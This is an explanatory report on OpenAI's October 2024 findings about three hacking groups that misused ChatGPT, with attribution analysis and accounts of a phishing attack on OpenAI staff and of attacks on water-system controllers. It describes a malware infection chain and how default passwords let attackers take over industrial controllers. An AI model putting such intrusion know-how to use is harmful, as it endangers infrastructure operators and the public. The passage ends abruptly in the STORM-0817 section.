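# OpenAI's October 2024 reporting on SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817

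## What did OpenAI report in October 2024, and how did it find these accounts?

OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) is a 54-page report on people who misused ChatGPT and its other AI models for hacking, propaganda and spam. Ben Nimmo and Michael Flossman wrote it, and OpenAI released it on 9 October 2024. Three of its eleven case studies concern hacking groups. SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspects of working from China, sent malicious emails to OpenAI employees. CyberAv3ngers, which has suspected ties to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, is best known for attacks on water systems. STORM-0817, based in Iran, was building spyware for Android phones. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of all three groups.

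In security research, a *threat actor* is a person or group that carries out hostile activity online. Each security firm works from its own evidence and picks its own names, so one actor can have several names. For example, Microsoft uses the name Forest Blizzard for a Russian military group that others call APT28 or Fancy Bear. When a firm isn't yet sure whether one actor is behind a set of incidents, it groups them as an *activity cluster*.

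Attackers often break into computers through *spear phishing*, sending deceptive messages written for a few chosen people to get them to open a malicious file or give up a password. The file may install a *remote access trojan* (RAT), malware that lets the attacker control the computer from afar. The attacker's *command-and-control (C2) server* sends commands to infected devices and receives stolen data from them. CyberAv3ngers targets *industrial control systems* (ICS), the computers and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment, and especially *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and machines.

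### What "more than 20 operations" counts

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft each published findings from their joint research on hackers' use of AI. Microsoft's post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), described five state-linked hacking groups from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China that were trying out large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. In May, OpenAI reported on covert influence operations, which push political messages while hiding who is behind them. In August, it reported on another, an Iranian operation that produced articles and comments about the US election. OpenAI's October report covers both hacking and influence operations.

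OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), the announcement released with the report, put the year's total at "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks". Some trade publications misreported these as 20 cyberattacks, an error that appears in the title of MSSP Alert's *OpenAI disrupts 20 cyber campaigns using its AI models*. Paganini's *Iran and China-linked actors used ChatGPT for preparing attacks* (2024) misdated the operations to 2023. The Record's *OpenAI disrupts 20 campaigns to misuse its tech* attributed them all to "nation-states and affiliates".

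Eight of the eleven cases in the October document have nothing to do with hacking. One is a network that spammed X users with gambling links. Another is a hoaxer, probably in the United States, who faked a ChatGPT error message to make an account look like a Russian troll's. OpenAI described the twenty-odd cases as a mix of cyber operations, influence operations and "other deceptive activity", but did not list them. If they include the five groups from February, as its wording suggests, the total includes eight hacking groups. OpenAI counted sets of users it had cut off, whether or not they had harmed anyone.

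### Four headings, one of them misleading

Each case study has parts on the actor, the group's behavior on ChatGPT and elsewhere, the completions and the impact. OpenAI adapted this scheme from one that researchers use to study online propaganda, which covers actor, behavior and content. It replaced "content" with "completions", the usual word for the text a language model produces in reply to a prompt.

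The word "completions" fits the propaganda cases, because the models' output became public posts that OpenAI could reproduce. In the hacking cases, the completions part mostly records requests. Its three tables have 32 rows in total, each describing a task that the user brought to the model, and none quotes an answer or mentions a refusal. The February post gave slightly more detail on this point, since Microsoft noted that the model had declined when Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, asked for code with potential malicious intent. OpenAI's wording does imply that the models often helped, since it wrote that STORM-0817 "used our models to debug malware", but readers cannot tell how good the help was.

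That gap is relevant to the last heading, impact, where OpenAI assessed how much *uplift* the models gave attackers. Uplift means what the models let an attacker do, or do faster, compared with search engines and other existing tools. OpenAI judged that the models gave little or no uplift in all three cases.

OpenAI has also put the cases on separate web pages, including *SweetSpecter* (2024) and *STORM-0817* (2024). These pages are dated 1 October 2024, eight days before the October report came out, but each has a note that the case was first published in that report. The date probably just stands for the month.

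### From a tip to a ban

All three investigations began outside OpenAI. The fullest account is the one for SweetSpecter, and it runs as follows.

1. In May 2024 a "credible source" told OpenAI that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter sending spear-phishing emails to the work and personal addresses of OpenAI employees.
2. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it thought the group had targeted, and found that existing filters had kept the emails out of their work inboxes.
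3. Investigators then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign. In security work this means the servers, domains and network addresses that a group operates through.
4. They found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure. Hackers reuse their machines, so a link of this kind can tie an account to a campaign even when nothing in the account's prompts gives its owner away.
5. They studied what the accounts had asked for, and OpenAI banned them.

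OpenAI did not disclose which piece of infrastructure matched, how many accounts there were, or when it closed them. It published even less about the two Iran-linked groups. It learned of CyberAv3ngers through "a tipoff" and of STORM-0817 through another tip from a credible source, but it did not describe how it used either tip to find the accounts.

In each case, OpenAI relied on outside sources for a lead and also based its identification of the group on "an assessment from a credible source". It did not name a source or say whether the three cases involved one source or several. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's trust in an unnamed party as grounds for attributing the accounts to CyberAv3ngers, for example, rather than to another hacker interested in water pumps.

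OpenAI credited its own internal investigations with finding four of the other eight cases, and public reporting or research by others with the remaining four. It credited internal investigation with none of the hacking groups. In the February cases, Microsoft collected activity from infrastructure that it already knew to be hostile, then passed it to OpenAI to look for matching accounts. All eight hacking groups that OpenAI described up to October 2024 therefore came to it through someone else. The October cases are only a sample, so OpenAI may well have caught other hackers unaided. A plausible reason for the pattern is that a tip supplies context that the prompts lack. A request to explain why a short script returns an error looks the same from a student as from a saboteur. A year later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating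 a text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on context.

After banning STORM-0817, OpenAI shared *indicators of compromise* (IOCs) with industry partners. These are technical traces, such as a domain or a file's fingerprint, that defenders can use to recognise an attack. OpenAI also published a domain and six file paths from the group's server. It reported no such step for the other two groups, though it praised cooperation with industry in general terms in the SweetSpecter case.

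During the SweetSpecter investigation, OpenAI's security teams used ChatGPT to analyse, sort, translate and summarise the attackers' conversations. OpenAI said this let them quickly draw insights from large amounts of data with little staff time. It also said that new AI tools had cut some steps from days to minutes across all its investigations, though the process still needed human judgment throughout. It gave no figures on how often the model mistranslated or missorted prompts. OpenAI expected later models to be able to analyse malicious attachments as well.

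### Microsoft's categories and what became of them

OpenAI classified the requests under seven labels, six of which came from a list of nine "LLM-themed TTPs" that Microsoft proposed in its February post. TTPs are *tactics, techniques and procedures*, the categories defenders use to sort what attackers do. Microsoft suggested adding its nine to ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of TTPs, which the American nonprofit MITRE maintains, or to ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of threats to AI systems. The table gives one request for each label OpenAI used and the number of rows that OpenAI filed under it.

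| Category | What it covers | One request | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weak points | A list of industrial routers common in Jordan (CyberAv3ngers) | 12 |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software and systems | Ways into the systems of a well-known carmaker (SweetSpecter) | 5 |
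| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or repairing short programs | Help with a tool that collects Instagram profiles (STORM-0817) | 5 |
| LLM-aided development | Building whole tools, including malware | Debugging Android spyware (STORM-0817) | 2 |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translation and writing that help to deceive people | New versions of a job-recruitment message (SweetSpecter) | 2 |
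| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making hostile activity look normal | Disguising a piece of code (CyberAv3ngers) | 2 |
| LLM-assisted post-compromise activity | What an attacker does once inside a computer | How to get at user passwords on a Mac (CyberAv3ngers) | 4 |

The last label, "post-compromise activity", is not on Microsoft's list. The closest label in the February post is "LLM-refined operational command techniques", which Microsoft applied to two Chinese groups and, for one of them, tied to "post-compromise behavior". Microsoft left the techniques label out of its final list of nine, so OpenAI appears to have added "post-compromise activity" itself, without comment. The column heading in OpenAI's tables, "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", is also slightly premature, because the labels were proposals and not part of ATT&CK.

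These labels overlap. OpenAI's summary of the SweetSpecter case mentions anomaly detection evasion, but no row in that group's table has that label. The closest request, for attachment names that filters would not block, is labeled social engineering. The row counts are therefore only a rough guide to what the groups wanted, especially since OpenAI presented the rows as examples, not a full log.

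MITRE has added attackers' uses of AI to ATT&CK gradually and under its own names. Version 15 came out on 23 April 2024, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2024), half a year before OpenAI's tables. It added one entry, "Artificial Intelligence", for attackers who obtain access to tools such as language models, and cited Microsoft's post. The next additions related to these categories came two years later in version 19, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 28 April 2026. For that version, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists "Generate Content", which covers phishing lures and fake personas, and "Query Public AI Services", which covers much of what Microsoft had called LLM-informed reconnaissance. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) also cites the February post, and one of its two examples is a North Korean group from that post. According to the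 October 2026 notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 adds more AI techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

AI may not need its own categories. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 hostile actions and could file every one under an ordinary ATT&CK heading. Disguised code, for example, belongs under the same heading whether a person or a model wrote it. But they found no way to record an AI system that carries out a chain of steps by itself and decides what to do next, and they were discussing that gap with MITRE. The 2024 labels would not have filled it, since all of them describe a person asking a model for help.

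### The middle of an attack

Across its cases, OpenAI wrote, threat actors most often used its models in an "intermediate phase", when they were drafting and debugging. By then they were online and had opened email and social media accounts, but they had not yet released any finished malware or posts. Email and internet providers ("upstream") can see actors making these preparations, social media platforms ("downstream") can see what they release, and the AI company can see the drafts its model helps to write.

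The best example is STORM-0817, which pasted unfinished code into ChatGPT. From that code, OpenAI could see what the spyware would collect, how the C2 server worked and which domain the group was using for tests, all before the system was fully operational. No victim's security software could have shown this, because the malware was still in development. MITRE warns in its entry on AI queries that much of this activity happens where the target organisation cannot see it.

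The other two groups are less clear examples of threat actors using OpenAI's models in the middle stage of an operation. SweetSpecter was already emailing malware to its targets when the tip arrived, so OpenAI learned of the group's preparatory work only after the malware was in use. Four of the CyberAv3ngers requests concern what to do after a break-in, although they don't prove that the group had broken in anywhere. Neither case contradicts OpenAI's claim, which covers only what happens "most often". Still, OpenAI's view of the middle stage was of little use in these cases until someone with access to different information told it where to look. OpenAI conceded part of this when it wrote that such insights cannot replace other defenses.

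Later data from Anthropic, a rival company, support the claim for most attackers, though less so over time. Guru and colleagues found that 69% of their 832 accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. In the second half of the year they studied, tool-building fell by 12% and the mapping of accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers had Claude run much of the intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft.

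## Who sent malware to OpenAI employees, and what did the same group ask ChatGPT?

### The emails of May 2024

SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI employees from a free email account, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed customer support, and attached an archive called "some problems.zip". According to *Security Brief*, published the same month by the email-security firm Proofpoint, the sender also wanted to contact "technical personnel". Opening the attachment on a Windows computer would have set off the following chain of events.

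1. The archive contained a Windows shortcut, a file that normally just opens a program or document. This one had a script hidden inside it.
2. Clicking the shortcut ran the script, which opened a Word document listing what looked like error messages from ChatGPT. The victim saw roughly what the email had promised.
3. In the background, the script decrypted a remote access trojan called SugarGh0st and started it.
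4. SugarGh0st contacted a C2 server and waited for commands.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research team, had discovered SugarGh0st and described it in November 2023. The malware can record keystrokes, take screenshots, use the webcam, copy or delete files and run any command its operator sends. It can also wipe the Windows event logs, which investigators check for traces of an intrusion. Its developers adapted it from Gh0st RAT, a trojan by the Chinese group C.Rufus Security Team. Gh0st RAT's source code has been public since 2008. The copy sent to OpenAI had the internal version number 2024.2 and accepted fewer commands than the one Talos had examined.

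Proofpoint called the campaign "extremely targeted", though it did not find the malware or the infection chain technically sophisticated. It counted fewer than ten recipients, all of whom appeared to be directly connected to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. In October, OpenAI identified itself as the target. Its report includes a picture of the email, supplied by Proofpoint, and the attachment has the same name in both companies' accounts.

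OpenAI understood this to be the first time anyone had publicly identified a US AI company among the group's targets, but Proofpoint had already described the target in May without naming it. OpenAI mentions only its own employees as recipients of the emails, while Proofpoint's opening lines refer to organisations in academia, private industry and government service. Some recipients may have worked elsewhere and had ties to OpenAI, but neither company explained the difference.

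Proofpoint had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns since Talos's first report. Their targets included a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a government organisation in South Asia. Almost all the recipients' email addresses appeared to be public.

### Work inboxes and personal ones

OpenAI reported that its filters stopped the messages sent to corporate addresses. For personal addresses, it wrote only that the spear phishing was unsuccessful. It did not say how it knew this, whether the employees' email providers had blocked the messages, or whether anyone had opened the attachment.

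OpenAI's detailed account of the blocking mentions only corporate emails, and a company's filters do not normally screen its employees' private mail. The blocking may therefore not have covered personal addresses, although OpenAI wrote in its impact assessment that its security mechanisms blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes", which could be read as including both. An employee's home computer can be useful to a spy because it may hold work passwords and usually has weaker monitoring than an office machine. There is no sign that the attack succeeded through personal email, but the public evidence that it failed is OpenAI's statement.

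### AI companies as espionage targets

Proofpoint thought the sender was likely seeking non-public information about generative AI, because of the choice of recipients, their small number and the AI-themed message. It also cited an 8 May 2024 Reuters report on US plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI, and suggested that such limits might push Chinese-aligned hackers to target people with access to the technology.

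The Reuters report itself cannot have prompted the campaign, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files on the day the report came out, and Cisco Talos found that the attackers' command-and-control domain dated from March. The broader policy could still have been a motive. No infection from these emails is known, so investigators could not watch what the operators searched for, which is often the best evidence of what a spy wants.

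AI companies have other reasons to expect such attempts. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, noted that US prosecutors had charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. He added that China's government has repeatedly denied US allegations of cyberattacks. ESET's *APT Activity Report* (2026), covering October 2025 to March 2026, listed a China-aligned group, NegativeGlimmer, that had compromised "an AI and robotics company". ESET also linked some targeting in South Korea to Beijing's interest in the technologies prioritised in its "Made in China 2025" industrial policy.

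### What SweetSpecter asked ChatGPT

OpenAI listed twelve examples of requests from the ChatGPT accounts it tied to the campaign. None concerns AI companies, so they add little evidence about the motive.

Five of the twelve are reconnaissance. The users asked about weaknesses in various applications and about specific entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. They asked which content management systems, the software behind many websites, were popular abroad, and how people build tools that scan the whole internet. They also asked how to find copies of Log4j, a widely used logging component, that were still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a severe flaw public since December 2021.

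OpenAI classified two requests as vulnerability research. One was about getting into a carmaker's systems. The other was about using sqlmap, a free tool for testing databases, to plant a *web shell*, a small program that lets an intruder control a web server remotely.

The group also asked for help with code in three more requests. One was for an extension for a cybersecurity tool, and two were for software that sends text messages automatically, including to numbers the attacker chose. OpenAI classed one of the text-message requests as scripting. It classed the other as development because the code was part of a larger framework. It did not disclose what the messages contained. Phishing is an obvious use for such a tool, but a business that sends delivery notices could make the same request.

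The remaining two requests fall under social engineering. In one, the users asked for topics that would interest government employees and attachment names that filters would not block. In the other, they supplied a job-recruitment message and asked for variations of it. The request about government employees fits OpenAI's statement that the group was phishing governments at the same time as OpenAI's staff. OpenAI did not date the requests, so it is unclear whether that one came before or after the May 2024 emails.

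OpenAI did not say that ChatGPT had produced the emails to its employees or the malware attached to them. It listed only examples of the requests, so someone may also have asked for help with the emails. There is good evidence that the attackers reused old material for the malware. Proofpoint found the shortcut file nearly identical to those Talos had published in 2023, with many of the same forged timestamps.

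Some press coverage claimed much more. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese and Iranian hackers use ChatGPT and LLM tools to create malware* described SweetSpecter, OpenAI's name for the people behind the emails, as a phishing method created with ChatGPT accounts. It also reported over twenty cyberattacks "all created via ChatGPT" and dated Talos's first report to November 2024 instead of November 2023.

### One name for a cluster, a backdoor and a group

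The Washington Times (2024) credited OpenAI with the name SweetSpecter, but two security firms had used it in May 2024 for different things.

Proofpoint called the activity behind the emails UNK_SweetSpecter. It uses the prefix "UNK_" for activity clusters it has not observed enough to name permanently. OpenAI dropped the prefix, which had marked the grouping as provisional.

The name SweetSpecter comes from *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 gave the name to a *backdoor*, malware that keeps a way into a computer open for an intruder, because the backdoor resembled SugarGh0st. Unit 42 found it in a campaign against at least seven government entities. The group behind the campaign, which Unit 42 then called TGR-STA-0043, broke into mail servers and searched them for material on embassies, military operations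 and political meetings.

In a June 2024 post, Cisco Talos gave SugarGh0st's operators a third name, SneakyChef. It assessed with medium confidence that they were likely Chinese-speaking, up from low confidence in November 2023. The abstract of *Sweet and Spicy Recipes for Government Agencies by SneakyChef*, a Talos researcher's AVAR talk, raised this to high. The abstract gives the same grounds as the June post: language preferences, the use of Gh0st variants and the choice of targets. Any new evidence behind the increase is therefore not public.

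| Source | Name | What it refers to | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | UNK_SweetSpecter | The activity cluster behind the emails | Saw signs of Chinese-language operators; could not tie them to a state objective with high confidence |
| Cisco Talos | SneakyChef | The operators of SugarGh0st | Likely Chinese-speaking: low, then medium, then high |
| Unit 42 | SweetSpecter | A backdoor | High that it contains some Gh0st RAT code |
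| Unit 42 | TGR-STA-0043 | The group that used the backdoor | High that it is one actor working for Chinese state-aligned interests |
| OpenAI | SweetSpecter | The senders of the emails and likely owners of the accounts | "Suspected China-based", on a credible source's assessment |

### How well the links hold

The link between Proofpoint's cluster and Cisco Talos's SneakyChef is strong. Proofpoint found that the C2 domain in the May 2024 campaign had briefly shared a server address with an older domain that Talos had published in 2023 and that imitated Google Drive. Talos saw traffic to both domains in its own records and discussed both as SneakyChef's. The matching shortcut files also support the link. Talos was slightly more careful about the emails to AI experts, which it presented as a sign of SugarGh0st's "wider adoption".

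The published link to Unit 42's group consists of similarities between two pieces of malware. Unit 42 reported that the group's backdoor and SugarGh0st use the same location in the Windows registry, where programs store settings, and the same month-and-year format for campaign labels. None of the command-and-control (C2) domains Unit 42 listed appears in the Proofpoint or Talos posts.

Descent from Gh0st RAT is weak evidence of who is using a piece of malware, because anyone can adapt the code. In another investigation, Unit 42 found a different China-aligned cluster using a variant called FluffyGh0st. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Abuse Microsoft SQL Servers to Deploy Monero Miner and Gh0st RAT*, reported attackers installing Gh0st RAT together with software that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's machine, which is unlikely to be a priority for spies. The features shared specifically with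 SugarGh0st are better evidence, but two groups could have the same developer or supplier.

The groups' methods differ as well. The group Unit 42 followed got in through known flaws in Microsoft Exchange mail servers, while SugarGh0st usually arrives by phishing. SweetSpecter did ask ChatGPT about web shells and unpatched servers, which would fit the group Unit 42 followed, but this is weak evidence of a link because a great many hackers are interested in both.

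The strongest claim that the groups are connected comes from The Hacker News (2024), which wrote that SneakyChef and Operation Diplomatic Specter were the same campaign, and later added that Talos had confirmed links between them. It published no technical evidence for this, and "links" could mean anything from a shared supplier to a single team. Malpedia's *SneakyChef*, an entry in a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists no other names for the group.

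### Whose history did OpenAI describe?

OpenAI merged these accounts when it introduced SweetSpecter, and seems to have combined one group's starting date with another's targets. It wrote that the group had emerged in 2023 and that earlier reporting had shown it targeting "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia". Unit 42 had used those same words for Operation Diplomatic Specter, and OpenAI linked to Unit 42's report twice, alongside the Talos and Proofpoint posts. But Unit 42 traced its campaign back to at least late 2022. The 2023 date fits SugarGh0st, which Talos first saw in use in August 2023 against Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and targets in South Korea.

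The description of the targets could still be right. In June 2024, Cisco Talos listed likely SugarGh0st targets in Angola, India, Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan, as well as a Saudi embassy in Abu Dhabi. The list also included Latvia, which is outside all three regions in the description. Talos inferred the targets from decoy documents and had only low confidence in the list. OpenAI did not link to the Talos post.

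The mix-up affects how firmly the emails to OpenAI employees can be tied to the Chinese state. Unit 42 has a fair amount of evidence about the group it studied, which worked office hours in China's time zone, left Mandarin comments in its code and used infrastructure that Unit 42 had seen only Chinese state hackers use. This evidence applies to the senders of the OpenAI emails only if they belong to the same group. Without that evidence, the case rests mainly on language traces, the choice of malware and the choice of targets, plus whatever OpenAI's unnamed source knew. Proofpoint wrote that it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. The remaining evidence supports calling the senders "suspected China-based" but not "Chinese state hackers".

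Some reference works claim more than the original reports did. *Sweet Specter*, a profile by FortiGuard Labs, the research team of the security company Fortinet, treats the senders of the OpenAI emails as the group that used the two backdoors Unit 42 described and exploited the Exchange flaws. It also states that their goal was corporate espionage, where Proofpoint had offered only a likely motive, and says they are believed to be affiliated with APT27, an older Chinese hacking group. Unit 42 had reported overlaps with APT27 but no affiliation. The group it described shared infrastructure with APT27 and used a copy of Gh0st RAT containing a line of text that also appeared in the variant from a 2015 APT27 operation. Defenders who relied on the profile might search for the wrong traces.

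### Reporting since 2024

Unit 42 has since given its group, TGR-STA-0043, a permanent name, Phantom Taurus. Infosecurity Magazine's *New China-Aligned Hackers Hit State and Telecom Sectors* dates the change to 30 September 2025. By then the group had begun to take data directly from databases as well as from email servers. Unit 42 still listed the SweetSpecter backdoor among the group's tools, but not SugarGh0st, and it mentioned neither SneakyChef nor OpenAI. It wrote that it had not seen the group's servers and domains in any other actor's operations. A year and a half after the emails, Unit 42 had published nothing that tied its group to them.

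SneakyChef may have remained active. In 2026, Cyber Security News covered a report by the security firm Bitdefender on an intrusion at a Central Asian government body. Bitdefender first detected the activity around October 2025 and found that it had gone on for most of a year. One lure impersonated Uzbekistan's interior ministry. Bitdefender had medium confidence in a link to China, partly because the activity overlapped with SpiceRAT, another trojan that Cisco Talos attributes to SneakyChef. In 2024, Talos had seen SneakyChef send SpiceRAT and SugarGh0st from the same email address. The intrusion connects to SugarGh0st only through SpiceRAT. Its target was a government, the kind of victim SneakyChef had pursued before it targeted OpenAI.

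## What did the two Iran-linked groups use ChatGPT for?

CyberAv3ngers and STORM-0817 both have suspected or reported ties to Iran, but OpenAI reported no link between them. CyberAv3ngers, which had already attacked water systems, asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment, passwords and common hacking tools. STORM-0817 asked for help with spyware it was still writing and with gathering information about people.

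### CyberAv3ngers' attacks on water systems

CyberAv3ngers has claimed attacks on Israeli targets since 2020, and several of the claims were false. In September and October 2023, it claimed both real and invented attacks on its Telegram channel, according to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA wrote the advisory with other American agencies and foreign partners, and they updated it in December 2024, two months after OpenAI's report.

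The group's best-documented campaign began on 22 November 2023. At sites across the United States, the group broke into PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics and put a message on their screens: "You have been hacked, down with Israel." In the same message, it declared all Israeli-made equipment a target.

One of the first victims was the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, which serves about 22,000 people near Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania. The attackers shut down a controller at a station that regulates water pressure for two townships. An alarm went off, and staff switched to manual operation. In *Iranian-Linked Cyber Army Had Partial Control Of Aliquippa Water System*, on the local news site BeaverCountian.com, the authority's chairman said that the pump was on its own computer network and that the attackers had not reached the treatment plant. The same site's *Cyber Attack On Aliquippa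 Water Caused $20,000 In Damage* reported that the attack briefly affected water pressure, but WHYY's *Cybersecurity at water utilities a national concern after Pa. water authority hacked* reported that customers weren't affected, so any change was probably slight.

CISA and its partners counted at least 75 devices compromised between November 2023 and January 2024, probably in four waves. At least 34 were in the US water and wastewater sector. *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), by the US intelligence office CTIIC, gives a lower figure of 29 attacks up to April 2024. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because one attack can involve several devices.

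In the December 2024 update, CISA and its partners disclosed that the attackers had replaced the controllers' programs with empty ones, which stopped the devices from working as intended, and had changed settings to keep operators from repairing them remotely. The attackers had also prepared a separate replacement program for each type of device, which takes more work than defacing a screen. The first official accounts had made the campaign sound like vandalism. In February 2024, for instance, the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure* described hackers who "posted images on the screens" of controllers.

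### The outage in County Mayo

The campaign's clearest effect on the public was in Ireland, where a small private water scheme in the Erris area of County Mayo lost its supply for two days. The Record's *Two-day water outage in remote Irish region caused by pro-Iran hackers* quoted a government spokesperson who said about 160 households were affected. Quinn's *Anti-Israeli hackers leave 180 Mayo homes without water in cyberattack* gave the figure as 180 homeowners and reported that the scheme's usual phone alerts never came. A caretaker went to the pumphouse and found "You have been hacked" on the screen. It took all of Friday to bypass the controller so that the water could flow under manual control.

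WaterISAC, an American body that shares security information among water utilities, reported on 7 December in *Irish Utility Experiences Water Disruption* (2023) that the outage had happened the week before. The two days were therefore probably 30 November and 1 December. On 1 December, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Active Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs* (2023) that attackers were exploiting these controllers in Ireland.

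The Irish spokesperson did not name the attackers. The Record wrote that the outage "appears to be" the work of CyberAv3ngers, and the message on the screen is consistent with that, but OpenAI listed it among the group's attacks without qualification. OpenAI also wrote that the group typically targets infrastructure associated with "Israel, the United States, or Ireland", which probably overstates its interest in Ireland. The spokesperson said the exploitation was global and nothing suggested the attackers had singled out Irish services. The scheme seems to have been attacked because it owned an Israeli-made controller.

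The outage also seems to conflict with the US Treasury's statement two months later that the operation "did not disrupt any critical services". Treasury may have meant only American services, although the same announcement refers to other affected countries.

### Attribution and sanctions

CyberAv3ngers calls itself a hacktivist group, meaning its members hack for a political cause. The US government regards it as a persona, a public identity that state hackers use as cover. On 1 December 2023, CISA and its partners attributed the Unitronics attacks to hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

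On 2 February 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Hamid Reza Lashgarian, head of the Guard's Cyber-Electronic Command, and five of the command's senior officials. The sanctions block any property the six have in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. In August the State Department offered up to $10 million for information on them.

Kovacs, in *US Offering $10 Million Reward for Iranian ICS Hackers*, called the six men members of CyberAv3ngers. But Treasury's announcement does not name the group, and its stated ground for sanctioning the men is that they are leaders or officials of the command, not that any of them took part in the hacking. VOA's *Reward Money for Information on Iranian Government Hackers*, a US government editorial, described CyberAv3ngers as a unit of the command. The joint advisory used the looser word "affiliated", which leaves open how the group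 is organised.

### Why the controllers were easy to break into

Water utilities often connect their PLCs to the internet so that staff can check a distant pump without driving to it. Manufacturers commonly ship such devices with an easily found default password that is the same on every unit, and rely on the buyer to change it. The owners of the hacked Unitronics devices had kept the default password or set none.

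An attacker therefore had to find a controller reachable from the internet and log in to it. This required neither malware nor a way to bypass the login. The attacker then had the same control over the device as its administrator.

The same approach worked at one site after another. CTIIC said vulnerable water systems are easier to compromise because a few vendors supply most of this equipment and the systems operate in similar ways. It added that operators have limited time and money for security. The United States has more than 50,000 water utilities, many of them small, and Aliquippa's utility had never received outside help with cybersecurity, according to WHYY. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed that states audit the cybersecurity of water systems, but it withdrew the rule in October, a month before the attacks, after three states sued.

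### What CyberAv3ngers asked ChatGPT

OpenAI's *CyberAv3ngers* (2024), the web version of the case study, has the same 17 examples of requests as the October report. Sorted by purpose, they look like this:

| Purpose | What the users asked about | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding devices and companies | Industrial routers common in Jordan; electricity companies, contractors and common PLCs there; industrial protocols that can connect to the internet | 3 |
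| Default logins | Factory passwords for a Tridium Niagara device and a Hirschmann industrial router | 2 |
| Known weaknesses | Published flaws in three software products; scanning networks and compressed files for exploitable flaws | 3 |
| Writing and fixing code | An error in a short script; a program that communicates with industrial devices | 2 |
| Hiding code | Disguising code, including a script in an Excel file; running code under cover of a legitimate program | 3 |
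| After a break-in | Getting stored passwords out of Windows and Mac computers | 4 |

Two of the 17 examples mention Jordan, which was not on OpenAI's list of the group's typical targets. OpenAI wrote that the details of some requests suggested "an interest in, or targeting of" Jordan and Central Europe. None of the examples mentions Central Europe, so OpenAI must have based that part on requests it did not publish. It named no victim in either place.

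The questions about default logins fit the group's record, since the Unitronics attacks also relied on default logins. OpenAI described the questions as requests for the passwords of "various PLCs", but neither of its two examples is a PLC. Niagara is a platform for managing building systems such as heating and ventilation, and the Hirschmann device is a router, which connects industrial machines to a network. A router can be more useful to an intruder than a single PLC because it may give access to all the machines behind it. OpenAI did not disclose whether ChatGPT supplied either password.

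The program for communicating with industrial devices would have used Modbus, a protocol that equipment from many manufacturers supports. CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), its first alert after the Aliquippa attack, had described attackers probing for controllers with scripts specific to the protocol of Unitronics devices. A Modbus program would work with a much wider range of machines, but it is also an ordinary thing for an engineer to write.

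Some requests went beyond industrial equipment. The three products with published flaws were CrushFTP, which companies use to transfer files; the Cisco Integrated Management Controller, which lets administrators run servers remotely; and Asterisk, which handles internet phone calls. Earlier public reporting on CyberAv3ngers had focused on industrial systems, and OpenAI presented these products as further technologies the group "may seek to exploit". All four requests about what to do after a break-in also concerned ordinary computers.

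Together, these requests could mean that CyberAv3ngers was planning to enter organisations through their office systems and then move to the industrial ones, which would be harder than logging in to an exposed PLC. The requests could equally have come from someone learning general hacking skills with no particular victim in mind. Companies that run CrushFTP or Niagara still have a reason to check their updates and passwords, even if they own nothing made by Unitronics.

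### No known attack behind the requests

OpenAI did not link any of these requests to an attack. Its case study includes the Aliquippa and Mayo incidents only as background, with links to government and press reports. None of the 17 examples mentions Unitronics. OpenAI also gave no dates for the requests, so the users could have made them before, during or after the Unitronics campaign.

Asking for a router's default password shows an interest in getting into such routers, but it doesn't prove that the person tried the password on one. Evidence of an attempt would have to come from another source, such as the login records of a Jordanian electricity company, and OpenAI published no such evidence.

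### STORM-0817's unfinished spyware

STORM-0817 is much less well known. OpenAI linked to earlier reports on the other two groups but none on this one, and wrote only that it was based in Iran and that nobody had publicly identified it as using AI models before.

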